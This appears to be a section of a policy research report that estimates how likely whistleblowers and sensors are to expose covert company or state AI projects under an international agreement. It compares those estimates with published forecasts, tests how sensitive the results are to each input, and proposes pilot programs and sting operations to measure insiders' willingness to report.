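### Comparison with published forecasts

The closest published figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance that a covert project in its scenario both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10 percent. The figures above cover only the chance of staying hidden. Over ten years, insiders and sensors together would miss 16 percent of state projects if they were independent, and 30 percent if some governments were careful and others careless. The forecast then holds if a hidden project's chance of advancing fast enough is below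 64 percent in the first case, or 34 percent in the second. The forecasters think such a project would need more than a decade, so the chance could well be below both thresholds. Their conclusion depends on slow progress at least as much as on detection.

Other published judgments give no numbers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret, but the paper concerns training spread over many sites, so its conclusion may not apply to 500 people in one guarded building. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends whistleblower programs as a complement to other methods but says that public information is too thin to estimate what intelligence agencies could find by combining everything they have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible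 and ready within a year, but those ratings don't measure how many projects the sources would catch.

### The inputs that move the result most

The next table shows the chance of an insider's report within five years when one input changes at a time. The starting values were 84 percent for the company and 21 percent for the state project.

| Input | Range tried | Company | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
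| Insiders' yearly rate in the weapons cases | 0.5% to 7% | 45% to over 99% | 7% to 65% |
| People who knew in a typical weapons program | 1,000 down to 100 | 37% to 99% | 6% to 44% |
| People who would know in the AI project | Company 60 to 3,000; state 50 to 500 | 17% to over 99% | 2% to 21% |
| Factor for channels and protection | Company 1 to 20; state 0.5 to 5 | 17% to 98% | 7% to 54% |

For the state project, the weapons rate matters most because it rests on a single case. Archives could reduce the uncertainty. If governments named the first source for the five programs where it is still unknown, the number of first alerts from insiders could rise from one to as many as six. Clearance lists would also help, since historians have usable numbers for only two programs.

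For the company, the result depends mainly on how many people would recognize a violation and how willing they would be to report it. A pilot could measure both. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and exercises in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. A company could plant a harmless project that broke the rules, then count how many employees noticed it and how many of those reported it. Scher suggests sting operations that offer researchers places in a fake covert project. The share who reported the offer would be a first measurement of willingness based on behavior instead of poll answers.

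Automation could quickly make any such measurement outdated. If AI systems did so much of the work that a state project needed 50 people instead of 500, the chance of a report within five years would fall from 21 to 2 percent, even with the same rewards and promise of asylum.
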